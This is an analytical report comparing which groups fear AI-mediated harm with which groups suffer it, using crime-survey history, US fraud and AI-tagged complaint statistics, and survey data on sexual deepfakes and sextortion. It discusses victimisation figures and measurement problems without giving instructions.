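# Who fears harm from AI and who suffers it

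## Fear, risk and victimisation

The people who worry most about a danger are often not the people who suffer most from it. Criminologists have studied this mismatch since the late 1960s, mainly by comparing different groups' fear of crime with how often they become victims. Researchers can make the same comparison for AI-mediated harm, in which an AI system was the tool, the decision-maker or the product that caused the harm. Examples include a cloned voice in a fraudulent phone call and an automated refusal of a welfare claim.

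For *United States of Scams* (2026), Gallup surveyed 5,173 American adults. Of those aged 60 and over, 80% called scams a major threat, against 51% of those aged 18 to 39. Yet the share of people who had lost money to a scam in 2025 was similar at all ages. Only about 6% of the sample, or roughly 300 people, were victims, so the survey could have missed a modest difference between age groups. The 29-point difference in alarm is much less likely to be due to chance. Only 12% of respondents from affected households said that the scam involved AI or a deepfake (a convincing fabricated image, video or voice), though victims cannot always tell.

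A fear–harm gap is a difference between how worry varies across groups and how harm varies across them. It does not depend on the total amount of either. If every group worried ten times more than its losses seemed to warrant, the country would have much excess fear but no fear–harm gap.

### Fear, likelihood, concern and victimisation

Much confusion in this area comes from treating answers to different survey questions as if they measured the same thing. Fear is an emotion. Warr (2000), in *Fear of Crime in the United States*, a review of three decades of research, defines it as alarm or dread in response to present or expected danger. Surveys mostly measure fear of expected danger, which psychologists would call anxiety. The standard American question, which pollsters have put to national samples since the 1960s, is whether there is anywhere within a mile of home "where you would be afraid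 to walk alone at night".

People also fear for others. Warr distinguishes personal fear from "altruistic" fear for children, partners and friends, and complains that researchers had hardly measured altruistic fear. Personal worry, in the broad sense, covers fear for oneself and for one's family, and the two can differ a good deal. *Fear of Crime in the U.S.* (Lopez and Graham, 2026) analysed a poll of 2,000 adults for the Council on Criminal Justice, an American research organisation. It found that 18% often or very often worried about becoming a crime victim themselves, while 31% worried that often about a family member becoming one.

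Perceived likelihood, or perceived risk, is a person's own estimate of the chance of being harmed. Lopez and Graham asked respondents how worried they were about each of 27 offences, and then how likely they thought they were to become a victim of it. Verbal harassment ranked first for likelihood but eighth for worry. More respondents were very or extremely worried about murder (10%) than thought it likely (about 6%).

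Fear of an offence depends on how serious people think it is as well as how likely. Warr (1994), in *Public Perceptions and Reactions to Violent Offending and Victimization*, describes a study in which he and Mark Stafford asked Seattle residents to rate 16 offences from 0 to 10 for how much they feared them, how likely they thought them, and how serious. Perceived likelihood alone accounted for 3% of the variation in fear between offences, and seriousness alone for 31%. A model that multiplied the two accounted for 93%. An offence had to seem both likely and serious before people feared it much. Residents rated murder the most serious offence, but it came tenth on fear because they thought it so unlikely. Burglary of an empty house came first. These figures describe averages for offences, not differences between people, but they are good evidence that a question about likelihood is a poor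 substitute for a question about fear.

Societal concern is the judgement that something threatens people in general. Gallup asked "how much of a threat do you think scams pose" to individuals in the United States, and a respondent can answer "major" without expecting to lose any money. The 80% figure for older Americans therefore measures societal concern, not how many of them fear scammers. When Gallup asked how often people worried that someone they cared about would lose money in a scam, the 40-to-59 age group stood out.

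Actual victimisation is an event. Gallup asked respondents "have you ever been deceived by a scammer into losing money?" and then asked about the calendar year 2025. Respondents may forget, feel ashamed or never notice the deception, but the question has a factual answer. People's sense of how likely such events are matches the facts only loosely. In data from four cities that Warr cites, residents knew which crimes were more common, but they overestimated how often rare crimes happened and underestimated common ones. A power function, *y* = *ax*<sup>*b*</sup>, described the relation between the actual frequency *x* and the perceived frequency *y*.

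### Counting the harm

One measure of harm is prevalence, the share of a group harmed at least once in a stated period. The length of the period greatly affects the figure. 6% of American adults told Gallup that they had personally lost money to a scam in 2025, and 24% that they had done so at some time in their adult lives. Older people have had more years to become victims, so lifetime and annual figures can rank age groups differently.

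Severity is how bad the harm is for those who suffer it, in money, hardship or distress. These do not always increase together. Gallup interviewed a woman in her sixties who had lost $100 to a fake job offer. Her household relied on food pantries, and she estimated that the money would have bought a month's petrol. A wealthier victim might lose fifty times as much with less disruption. A group can therefore have ordinary prevalence but unusually high severity, so anyone who calls it "the most harmed" needs to say in which sense.

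Fear has the same two dimensions, how many people feel it and how strongly. Warr points out that one population may contain a small number of terrified people and another a large number of mildly uneasy ones, and that a yes-or-no question about walking at night does not distinguish them very well. In Lopez and Graham's poll, 77% of respondents had at least some worry about identity theft, but only 20% were very or extremely worried.

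Figures for harm come mainly from victimisation surveys and complaint data. A victimisation survey asks a sample of people about harm they suffered, whether or not they reported it. Complaint data count the harms that people reported to an authority, such as the police, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The two can give very different totals. *British Crime Survey* (Hough and Mayhew, 1983) reported on interviews with 11,000 people in England and Wales. The interviews pointed to around four times as many offences of property loss and damage as the official statistics contained, and around five times as many violent offences. Many victims had not gone to the police because they thought the crime too trivial.

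Scams show the same pattern. Only 13% of the scams that people told Gallup about had been reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement. Gallup estimated losses in 2025 at $68 billion, against the FTC's $16 billion. Gallup's estimate is imprecise because it depends heavily on a few very large losses (the 95% confidence interval runs from $33 billion to $114 billion), but even the low end is twice the FTC's total.

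Uneven reporting distorts comparisons between groups more than low reporting does. Victims reported 3% of scams under $125 to federal authorities, and 20% of those of $2,000 or more. If two age groups of equal size each had 1,000 victims, but one group's losses were all under $125 and the other's were all $2,000 or more, the first would produce 30 federal complaints and the second 200. The complaints alone would suggest that the second group was victimised nearly seven times as often. Differences in confidence, shame or knowledge of where to complain could distort the comparison in the same way.

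Surveys record only the harms that respondents notice, remember and are willing to disclose. This makes some AI-mediated harms especially hard to measure, since a job applicant rejected by an algorithm may never learn that one was involved. Gallup's survey also left out anyone under 18. Complaint data are better for rare and severe harms, because even a large survey sample may include few victims or none. But a good victimisation survey should generally carry more weight than a complaint count in judging which groups are harmed more often.

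### The finding from crime surveys

In 1967 a US presidential commission on law enforcement declared that "the most damaging of the effects of violent crime is fear". Until then, according to Warr, criminologists had largely assumed that fear was proportional to objective risk, and saw little need to study it separately. Police records were a poor test of that assumption because they left out unreported crimes. From the early 1970s the US Census Bureau ran large victimisation surveys, which let researchers compare how often different groups were victims of crime with how much fear those groups reported.

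Fear of crime did not match reported victimisation. In 1973, 59% of American women and 20% of men said there was somewhere near home where they would be afraid to walk alone at night, according to the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics' *Respondents reporting whether they feel afraid to walk alone at night*. *Coping with Crime* (Skogan and Maxfield, 1980) examined the pattern through interviews with thousands of residents of Chicago, Philadelphia and San Francisco and the Census Bureau's victim surveys in the same cities. Women were almost three and a half times as likely as men to feel "very unsafe" alone on their own streets at night. On a four-point scale of fear, with race and income held constant, women scored 0.46 points higher than men, and people aged fifty or older scored 0.66 points higher than younger people. But in every major category of crime, women and older people were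 less likely to report having been victims. Skogan and Maxfield called this a paradox, and later researchers kept the term.

Other surveys had similar results. Skogan, in *Fear of Crime Among the Elderly*, used five of them and found that older people were victimised less than average in almost every category of offence but were the most fearful age group. In Britain, Hough and Mayhew found that young men who went out several evenings a week and drank heavily were most at risk of violence. The elderly were the least likely victims, but 60% of elderly women in inner cities felt very unsafe walking after dark.

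In the classic studies, the paradox was confined to sex and age. Black and poorer residents of Skogan and Maxfield's three cities were also more fearful than average, but victim surveys showed that these groups were victimised more often. Nationally, Black Americans suffered rape and robbery at about two and a half times the rate of white Americans, and people in the lowest income bracket at about three times the rate of those near the top.

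Some criminologists deny that women's fear of crime is paradoxical. Young (1992), in *Fear of Victimization and Victimization Rates Among Women*, argues that victims grossly under-report rape and domestic assault, and that most of these victims are women, so official figures showing men as twice as likely to be victimised are probably wrong. On this view, women's fear is a reasonable response to violence that the statistics miss. Smith and Torstensson (1997), in *Fear of crime*, tested this with a survey in Stockholm and concluded that hidden victimisation was unlikely to account for women's level of fear. Their results fitted better with women being more vulnerable and men tending to play down risk. The disagreement is partly about the facts and partly about whether any survey can find them, since women who conceal violence from one interviewer may well conceal it from another.

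Another objection, which Skogan and Maxfield themselves raised, is that a low victimisation rate should not be equated with low risk, since physically vulnerable people more often took precautions that limited their exposure. Someone who never goes out after dark will rarely be robbed in the street, but we learn little from that about how safe the street would be for her.

The age half of the finding is less reliable because it depends heavily on the question asked. The standard question about walking alone at night does not mention crime. It still showed a modest age gap among Americans in 1996, when 48% of those aged 65 and over said they were afraid, against 39% of those under 30 (Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics, *Respondents reporting whether they fear walking alone at night near their home*). *Elderly women and fear of violent crime* (Pain, 1995) found elderly women no more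 concerned about violent crime than younger women. The British government similarly told Parliament in 1996 that older people were more anxious about being out alone after dark but no more worried about specific crimes than the young (Hansard, the official record of debates, 1996).

In the newest American data, Lopez and Graham's 2026 poll, women still reported more worry than men about every offence except online theft, although of the five offences Lopez and Graham examined in detail, only sexual assault showed a statistically significant difference. Older adults generally worried slightly less than younger ones, but worry about online theft was essentially unrelated to age, and worry about identity theft rose slightly with it. These are simple correlations, unadjusted for income, health or other factors. Still, they are a reason not to assume that older people fear every crime more, or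 to apply the twentieth-century pattern to AI without checking.

### Three practical questions

The comparison bears on decisions that companies and governments make about AI, including whose views they seek. Some developers use public surveys, votes or deliberations to help decide how an AI model should behave. Asking participants what alarms them may produce a different list of priorities than asking what has happened to them.

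A default safeguard applies unless the user turns it off, so it can protect people who were never worried enough to look for a setting. Whether it reaches the people at greatest risk depends on where the company applies it and who switches it off. When writing laws, legislators hear from anxious constituents, victims who come forward and agencies that count complaints, but a group in which harm is common may be poorly represented in all of these.

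## Who loses money to fraud, and where AI is involved

American pollsters and agencies have counted fraud more thoroughly than any other harm involving AI, but most of their figures cover all fraud, with or without AI. Victims rarely know whether a chatbot wrote the message that deceived them, or whether the celebrity in an investment advertisement was AI-generated. This section first covers who loses money to fraud in general, then how far that pattern applies to fraud involving AI.

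### Income, education and ethnicity

In Gallup's survey, the share of adults who lost money to a scam in 2025 hardly varied with age, but it was higher among lower-income adults, people of colour and those without a bachelor's degree. These differences were statistically significant but apparently not large. Gallup says households at or below the median income were victims at "slightly higher rates", and notes that demographic characteristics were generally a poor predictor of who lost money.

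A real difference between groups can still be of little use in predicting which individuals will lose money. Suppose 7% of one group and 5% of another lost money to fraud in a year. In a group of ten million people, the higher rate would mean 200,000 more victims, which matters to anyone planning a prevention campaign, but 93% of that group would have lost nothing. Income, education and ethnicity are also correlated, so comparing groups on each one separately does not show which matters most.

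Income makes a clearer difference to how much hardship a scam causes. Among scam-hit households earning less than $80,000 a year, about the American median, 28% called the scam a severe financial hardship and another 30% a moderate one, compared with 21% and 25% of scam-hit households of all incomes. The overall figures include the poorer households, so the gap between poorer and richer households must be wider than these differences.

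Losses were often small, with a median of $500, and half of victims lost between $125 and $2,000. Gallup compares this with a Federal Reserve estimate that 31% of American adults have enough savings to cover an unexpected expense of $500 at most. In two-thirds of cases, victims recovered nothing. Even in cases where victims got all their money back, 38% of respondents reported severe or moderate hardship. One woman in her fifties, who lived from one pay cheque to the next, had to scramble for three days until her money came back.

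Dollar totals don't show any of this, because a group with little money can suffer fraud more often and more severely than average yet add little to the national total. The same problem affects comparisons by age, because the best-known figures on older victims are dollar totals.

### Older victims

Complaint data give more detail on age. The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025), an annual report that Congress requires, analyses 2024 complaints in the Consumer Sentinel Network. This database holds complaints made to the FTC and those that law enforcement agencies and other organisations pass on.

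Per head, people aged 60 and over filed more fraud reports than people aged 18 to 59, but fewer reports of losing money. About 74% of the older group's reports mentioned no loss, and many of those described spotting a fraudulent phone call from someone posing as Medicare, Amazon or a bank. The FTC suggests that older people may be better at avoiding a loss when a fraudster contacts them, more inclined to report a near miss, or both.

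Older adults who did lose money lost more than younger adults. Their median reported loss was $900. Among those aged 80 and over it was $1,650, far higher than in any other age group. Per head, older adults were nearly twice as likely as younger adults to report a loss of more than $100,000. Losses of that size made up 5% of older adults' loss reports but 68% of the money they reported losing.

The larger losses partly reflect larger savings, since a fraudster can take $100,000 only from someone who has or can borrow that much. Baby boomers, now aged roughly 62 to 80, hold about 51% of the country's wealth, against 11% for millennials (Novak, 2026, *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting for Americans*).

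Very large losses also account for most of the recent growth. Between 2020 and 2024, the number of older people reporting any loss rose by 59%, while the number reporting losses over $100,000 rose by 351%. The trend continues in the FTC's next edition, which covers 2025. *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the $3 billion came from about 123,000 loss reports. The total in 2020 was about $600 million. *Reported fraud losses among older Americans hit $3 billion in 2025* (Inland News Today, 2026) reports that 6,769 people, or 6% of older people reporting a loss, lost at least $100,000 each and accounted for 70% of the money, so total losses could rise fivefold with a much smaller rise in the number of victims.

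The FTC's lower loss rate for older adults is roughly consistent with Gallup's flat rate across ages, because Gallup's sample was too small to rule out a modest difference. Victims are more likely to report large losses, which should inflate the number of complaints from older people, whose losses tend to be larger. Yet older adults filed fewer loss reports per head. They probably do not lose money to fraud more often than younger adults, unless shame or confusion stops a much larger share of older victims from reporting.

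Which age group is more likely to report losing money depends on the type of fraud. Older adults were five times as likely as younger ones to report a loss to a tech support scam, in which the caller pretends to fix a computer fault. They were nearly three times as likely to report a loss to a fake prize or lottery, 39% more likely for romance scams and 36% more likely for government impersonation scams. Younger adults were much more likely to report losses to online shopping fraud, fake jobs and investment scams. Older adults still lost more money to investment scams than to any other type of fraud, because their individual losses were so large.

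The very old are the hardest group to measure. In 2024, someone else, typically an adult child, spouse or carer, submitted about 16% of the FTC reports on people aged 80 and over, and the median loss in those cases was $6,000. Victims who need a relative to complain for them are unlikely to fill in an opinion survey. Gallup did ask respondents about other members of their household, but its 6% figure counts only the respondents. Somebody with dementia who lives alone may appear in neither count. Gallup's flat age pattern is therefore less reliable for people in their eighties than for those in their sixties.

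### Why the sources disagree

Most victims never report the fraud to a federal agency. Gallup found that 79% of victims told at least one organisation, but it was usually a bank (55%) or a payment app (25%). 10% told the FTC, and 7% told federal law enforcement. Of those who made no report, 75% thought reporting would not get their money back, and 58% were unsure where to go.

The FTC has tried to estimate how much money its complaints miss by dividing reported losses by the fraction of losses that people report, so a wrong guess about that fraction can change the estimate enormously. The best evidence on that fraction comes from Devesh Raval, an FTC economist, who in 2020 matched customer records from nine of the agency's legal cases against complaints about the same companies. On average, 2.0% of victims had complained in cases where the average loss was below $1,000, and 6.7% where it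 was higher. But none of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, and losses of that size made up 93% of the money reported in 2024.

The 2024 estimate uses those two rates. Reported losses under $1,000 were $154 million, which divided by 0.02 gives $7.7 billion. Larger reported losses were $12.6 billion, which divided by 0.067 gives about $188 billion. The total is $195.9 billion, of which the FTC attributes $81.5 billion to older adults. If everyone who lost $10,000 or more complained, the total falls to $31.3 billion and the older adults' part to $10.1 billion. Rijo reports that the equivalent range for older adults in 2025 was $13.3 billion to $119.5 billion.

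Neither end of the range is very plausible. In Gallup's survey, victims reported only 20% of scams to the federal government even when the loss was $2,000 or more, so the true reporting rate for large losses is almost certainly well below 100%, though it may be well above 6.7%. Using 20% in the FTC's formula for losses of $10,000 or more gives a total of roughly $78 billion for all ages in 2024, including about $30 billion for older adults. This calculation is rough because Gallup's rate is a share of scams rather than dollars, but the total is close to Gallup's own estimate of $68 billion for 2025.

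The assumed reporting rate also changes how unequal the losses look. Older adults bear 42% of the total in the FTC's high estimate and 32% in the low one. People aged 60 and over make up roughly three in ten American adults, so in the low estimate their share of losses is about the same as their share of the adult population. The excess in the high estimate depends mainly on very large frauds, and nobody has measured well how often those are reported.

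Missing ages add further uncertainty. Only about 45% of the fraud reports in the FTC's 2024 data gave the victim's age. When estimating losses, the FTC assumes that people who omitted their age had the same mix of ages as people who gave it and lost similar amounts. That may understate older adults' share of losses. Grosz and Raval found in 2024 that a redesign of the FTC's reporting website increased complaints and reduced missing ages, and that recorded complaints from older adults rose the most. Either the old website had deterred older people from reporting or they had omitted their age more often.

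The sources disagree partly because they count different things. Gallup left out identity theft and fraudulent card charges unless the victim had personally been tricked. It asked about identity theft separately and found that 6% of adults had suffered it in 2025. The FTC counts a fraud report whether or not anyone lost money. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center takes complaints about extortion, stalking and stolen data as well as fraud.

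Lifetime surveys, which ask whether people have ever lost money to a scam, add another disagreement because their figures accumulate with age. If every adult who had never lost money to a scam had a 1% chance of doing so each year, about 10% of people would have become victims after ten years of adulthood and about 40% after fifty. A lifetime survey would then find a victim rate about four times as high among people in their late sixties as among people in their late twenties, even though both groups faced the same risk in the latest year. Lifetime rates are therefore poor evidence that fraud currently affects older people more often.

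### AI-tagged complaints

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, which covers complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center, provides the main American figures on AI and fraud. It counts 22,364 AI-tagged complaints in 2025, meaning complaints that contain a reference to AI, with losses of $893 million. These accounted for 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of losses. The FBI has no comparable tag for older complainants in 2023 or 2024, so its age figures do not yet show a trend.

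The age pattern across all complaints, with or without AI, provides a baseline.

| Age of complainant | Complaints | Losses | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,000 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,000 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $17,500 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $29,500 |
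| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |
| Not given | 218,829 | $4.1 billion | $19,000 |

The average loss per complaint, rounded here to the nearest $500, rises steadily from the youngest age group to the oldest, with no sudden jump at 60. People in their fifties lose far more per complaint than people in their thirties. American agencies commonly divide the population into "older adults" and everyone else, which hides this pattern.

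People aged 60 and over filed 3,143 of the AI-tagged complaints, or 14%, but lost $352 million, or 39% of the total. Their average loss was about $112,000, against about $28,000 for everyone else. The same age group had a similar share of losses across all complaints, 37%, so these figures are little evidence that AI fraud falls harder on older people than internet crime in general does.

People aged 60 or over filed 20% of all complaints but only 14% of the AI-tagged ones. Both figures are too low, because about 22% of complainants gave no age and some of them must have been 60 or over. The FBI does not report how often ages were missing from AI-tagged complaints. If they were missing equally often, older people would account for about 18% of the tagged complaints that gave an age, compared with 25% of all complaints that gave one.

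The types of offence that older people report explain some of the shortfall. Nearly a quarter of their complaints concerned phishing or spoofing, in which criminals pose as a legitimate company to get passwords or financial details, and only about one phishing complaint in 240 mentioned AI. But if older people had mentioned AI at the overall rate for each type of offence, they would have filed roughly 4,000 AI-tagged complaints, not 3,143. Perhaps fraudsters use AI on them less often, or perhaps older victims are less likely to notice it or think to mention it. If the second explanation is right, the $352 million would understate their AI-related losses by more than the equivalent figure for younger people does.

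Investment fraud accounted for 71% of AI-tagged losses, or $632 million across 4,356 complaints. The FBI describes criminals using AI to carry on thousands of seemingly different conversations at once and to fabricate endorsements by celebrities and chief executives. Almost three-quarters of AI-tagged losses were in complaints that also mentioned cryptocurrency. Older people bore 39% of AI-tagged losses, close to their 41% share of losses from all investment fraud. The simplest explanation for the 39% is that most AI-tagged losses came from investment fraud, and older people have more to invest.

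The FBI puts losses from distress scams, such as calls in which a grandchild's cloned voice begs for bail money, at just over $5 million. That is less than 1% of its $893 million total for AI fraud, although such calls are a familiar example and AARP, the American membership organisation for older people, mentions them first when it describes the total. They may well be under-reported, and they can be very upsetting, but an older person worried about losing a lot of money has more reason to fear a fake trading platform.

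Companies bore some of the AI-tagged losses. In business email compromise, a fraudster impersonates an executive or supplier to redirect a payment. The 135 AI-tagged complaints of this type reported $30 million in losses. The FBI counts these complaints by the age of the person who files them, so a company's loss can appear in the over-60 figures if its 62-year-old finance director files the complaint.

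The FBI's tables do not break down AI-tagged complaints by sex, income, education or ethnicity. Gallup found that poorer adults and people of colour lose money to scams more often. The same may be true of AI fraud, but the complaint data cannot confirm it.

### Identifying AI's part in a scam

The FBI's tag can both undercount and overcount fraud that used AI. It misses every case in which the complainant did not know or did not say that AI was involved. It also covers complaints in which AI was only the bait, as when a fraudster sells shares in an imaginary AI trading system but writes every message by hand. Other complainants may suspect AI only because the deception was convincing. FBI analysts review complaints "as appropriate", but they can seldom inspect the software the criminals used.

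Victims are more likely to notice some uses of AI than others. A deepfake video may have mismatched lips, or a victim may later learn that the celebrity never made the advertisement, but a fluent email written by a chatbot looks like one written by a person. The FBI notes that AI-enabled synthetic content is becoming harder to detect, so a fall in AI-tagged complaints could mean that criminals were using AI less or that victims were noticing it less often.

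Direct questions produce higher figures. In Gallup's survey, 12% of respondents from scam-hit households said that AI or a deepfake was involved. They chose from a list of possible features, whereas someone complaining to the FBI has to mention AI. The FBI's 2.2% also covers offences that Gallup left out, such as data breaches. Within investment fraud, where one would expect AI to be common, 6% of complaints to the FBI were tagged as involving AI. Gallup surveyed 472 people from scam-hit households, and about 57 of them reported AI or a deepfake. The margin of error puts the share between roughly 9% and 15%, and there are far too few cases to compare age or income groups.

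The FBI counted $8.6 billion in losses from investment fraud, of which $632 million was tagged as involving AI. It argues from this gap that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. That may be right, but the figures would be the same if every victim had identified AI correctly and fraudsters had used it in only 7% of the losses. Settling the question would require evidence such as computers seized from the fraudsters or records from the companies whose AI models they used.

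Even perfect detection of AI use in fraud would not show how much money victims lost because of AI. Criminals ran romance scams and fake investment schemes long before chatbots existed. A fraud would be tagged as AI-involved even if the fraudster only used AI to correct the grammar in a message that would have worked anyway, in which case AI added nothing to the loss. It would get the same tag if the fraudster used AI to hold a thousand conversations instead of ten, which may have brought in hundreds of additional victims.

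Figures for fraud in general are a better starting point for comparing groups than figures for AI-tagged fraud, because they cover far more cases and do not depend on victims recognising AI. They would be misleading if AI had changed whom fraudsters reach, for instance by letting them write convincingly in languages they do not speak, or by making it worthwhile to spend weeks gaining the trust of someone with only a few hundred dollars. Losses would then shift towards immigrants and poorer people, but complaint totals would barely show it because these small losses are rarely reported to federal authorities.

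## Who is harmed by sexual deepfakes, chatbots and automated decisions

Harm from sexual deepfakes, chatbots and automated decisions leaves less evidence than fraud does. Fraud victims usually discover their loss and can see its size on a bank statement, but a woman may never see the fake nude image of her that strangers are sharing, and a job applicant can't tell whether software or a person rejected them. The figures differ greatly in quality. They come from victimisation surveys for sexual images, complaint data for blackmail, company statistics and lawsuits for chatbots, and court cases and press reports for automated decisions.

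### Sexual deepfakes of adults

A sexual deepfake is an image or video, made or altered with AI, that falsely shows a real person naked or having sex. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of research on AI risks, such abuse "overwhelmingly targets women and girls". In the British survey reported in *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), women were more than twice as likely as men to fear becoming a target.

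Surveys of people's own experiences give a less clear picture. In *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in May and June 2023. Of these, 2.2% said that someone had made, shared or threatened to share deepfake pornography of them since they turned 18. The rate was highest in Australia (3.7%), South Korea (3.1%) and Mexico (2.9%). Unexpectedly, men reported more of it than women.

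| What respondents said someone had done | Men | Women | Statistically significant? |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Made a deepfake of them | 1.6% | 0.7% | Yes |
| Threatened to share one | 1.6% | 0.8% | Yes |
| Shared one | 1.5% | 1.0% | No |

The usual evidence that women are the main targets comes from counting videos. Umbach and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate that 96% of deepfake videos online were sexualised images of actresses and female musicians. In such a count, a singer who appears in 5,000 videos has 5,000 times the weight of a private person who appears in one. A prevalence survey counts each victim once and is unlikely to include the singer. Video counts also miss deepfakes that blackmailers never publish. Some earlier studies found that men were more often the victims of sexual blackmail, which may be why the gap between the sexes was clearest for the making of deepfakes and for threats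 involving them.

There are reasons to doubt that men are victims more often. People can report only what they know about, and someone who makes a sexual deepfake for private use has no reason to tell the person it depicts. Men were almost twice as likely as women to be "quite familiar" with deepfake pornography, so they may have been better at recognising it. Only about 130 men (1.6%) said someone had made a deepfake of them, so a few dozen careless or joking answers could change the comparison. Men were also more than twice as likely as women to admit making deepfakes, which might mean that they are more likely both to make them and to be depicted in them, or that some of them ticked "yes" to everything. The polling firm, YouGov, did screen out bots and people who rushed through the questions.

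The survey also missed most still images. It counted respondents as victims only if they reported a digitally altered image, then said it was a video, and then said the video was a deepfake. Fake nudes made from ordinary photographs with "nudifying" apps would often fall outside that definition. The 2.2% figure was therefore probably too low even for 2023, and is a poor guide to the rate now.

*Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025) found that men and women were victims of this abuse at similar rates, but women reported greater harm. The paper used the same ten-country survey and covered real images as well as fake ones. Overall, 22.6% of adults had suffered some form of the abuse, with higher rates among younger and LGBTQ+ people. If deepfakes also harm women more, women could suffer more in total even if they were no more likely than men to be victims.

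General surveys include few women in public-facing work. UN Women and the data forensics company The Nerve surveyed women who defend human rights, or who campaign or report on such subjects. The sample was 641 women from nearly 120 countries, according to The Story Exchange. Nearly a quarter said they had experienced AI-assisted online violence, and 6% said someone had targeted them with deepfakes or other manipulated images. That 6% is only about 38 women, the images were not necessarily sexual, and women who have suffered abuse may be more willing to answer a survey about it. Still, 6% is several times the rate among women in the ten-country survey. Of all the women surveyed, 41% said they had started censoring themselves on social media to avoid further abuse.

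### Sexual deepfakes of children

Surveys of children produce higher figures. At least 1.2 million children in 11 countries reported that someone had turned images of them into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year, according to UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026). UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and Interpol extrapolated that total from household surveys of about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country. In some of the countries the rate was 4%, or one child in 25, in a single year. That is nearly twice the rate that adults in the ten-country survey reported for their whole adult lives, although the countries and questions differ. UNICEF's total does not separate boys from girls.

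In the United States, one teenager in 17 (about 6%) reported that someone had made a deepfake nude of them, according to *Deepfake nudes are a harmful reality for youth* by Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse. The full report, *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), uses a survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, so the estimate is based on reports from a few dozen victims.

The best evidence on boys and girls comes from Australia. *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking* (Cubitt, Logos and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,894 people aged 16 to 18, conducted in March and April 2026. It covered two experiences before the age of 18: having a sexual image of themselves shared without consent, and being asked online by an adult to talk about sex or send sexual images. Girls reported both more often, but among victims, 26.6% of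 boys said AI was involved, compared with 9.0% of girls.

Cubitt and colleagues conclude that AI-facilitated abuse "disproportionately targeted boys". Their percentages are shares of victims, and girls made up twice as many of the victims as boys, so the percentages don't show how common this abuse was among all boys and all girls. Multiplying each group's rate of victimisation by the share of its cases that involved AI gives the approximate prevalence.

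| Experience before age 18 | All girls | Girls, with AI | All boys | Boys, with AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sexual image shared without consent | 7.5% | 1.5% | 5.0% | 1.9% |
| Sexual request from an adult | 14.6% | 0.5% | 7.8% | 1.5% |
| Either | 18.9% | 1.7% | 10.6% | 2.8% |

Boys still have the higher rate, but the gap is much smaller and comes mostly from sexual requests. For shared images, the category that includes deepfakes, the difference between 1.5% and 1.9% is too small to mean anything in a survey of this size. Only about 24 boys and 17 girls reported any AI involvement.

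It is also harder for a child to tell whether a sexual request involved AI. The survey's definition included changing a voice or using a chatbot, so AI might have disguised an adult's voice or written the messages. A victim usually knows whether a photograph is genuine, but may have to guess about a voice. Boys were three times as likely as girls to have used AI to change a voice themselves (5.3% against 1.6%), which may make them quicker to suspect it. Cubitt and colleagues counted "I don't know" as no AI, which makes their totals conservative but could also widen the difference between the sexes if girls were more often unsure. The researchers sent out 39,196 invitations, and teenagers who agree to answer questions about sexual abuse may not be typical.

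People can easily confuse exposure to sexual deepfakes with victimisation. In a British survey by Internet Matters, a charity for children's online safety, 18% of teenage boys and 9% of girls had "an experience" with a nude deepfake, DIGIT reports. The charity counted sending a deepfake, seeing one online, using a nudifying app or knowing someone who had used one. Boys were more likely to be the creators and girls the victims.

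The cases that reach the press mostly involve girls. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, describe one at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, where fake nudes of female students circulated in 2023, and another in the Spanish town of Almendralejo. The Westfield police investigation stalled because nobody could produce the images, although students and staff said they had seen them in private group chats. These cases may attract attention partly because the victims are girls, so they are weak evidence about boys. The surveys suggest that many children of both sexes are victims of sexual deepfakes, but their results differ on how much the risk varies by sex.

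Complaint data would miss most of these children. In the Australian survey, about two-thirds of victims had told someone, but only 13% of those, or about 9% of all victims, had told an authority such as a teacher, a doctor, the police or a helpline. Among victims who told someone, girls were much more likely than boys to tell a parent (61% against 34%), so a count based on parents' reports would overstate the share of victims who are girls. Children also overestimate how readily they would speak up. In Thorn's survey, 62% of young people said they would tell a parent if someone made a deepfake nude of them, but only 34% of actual victims had done so.

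### Sextortion

Sextortion is blackmail in which someone threatens to share sexual images of the victim unless the victim pays, sends more images or meets another demand. With AI, a blackmailer can fabricate the images from an ordinary photograph. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025, including cases that didn't involve AI. The age pattern in these submissions is very different from that in investment fraud.

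| Age of complainant | Complaints | Losses | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Under 20 | 11,316 | $1.3 million | $110 |
| 20–29 | 22,061 | $7.3 million | $330 |
| 30–39 | 11,855 | $8.1 million | $680 |
| 40–49 | 7,791 | $6.5 million | $840 |
| 50–59 | 5,139 | $6.2 million | $1,200 |
| 60 and over | 6,121 | $14.9 million | $2,430 |

People in their twenties filed more than three times as many complaints as people aged 60 and over. Because the older group is nearly twice as large, the complaint rate among people in their twenties was roughly six times as high. The older group lost twice as much money, however. Ranking the age groups by money lost would put people aged 60 and over first and teenagers last, which is a misleading picture of the harm this crime does. Most teenagers have little money to lose, and the FBI describes blackmailers who use threats of exposure or violence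 to make children produce more images. Extortion of all kinds accounted for 39% of the complaints from people aged 17 and under.

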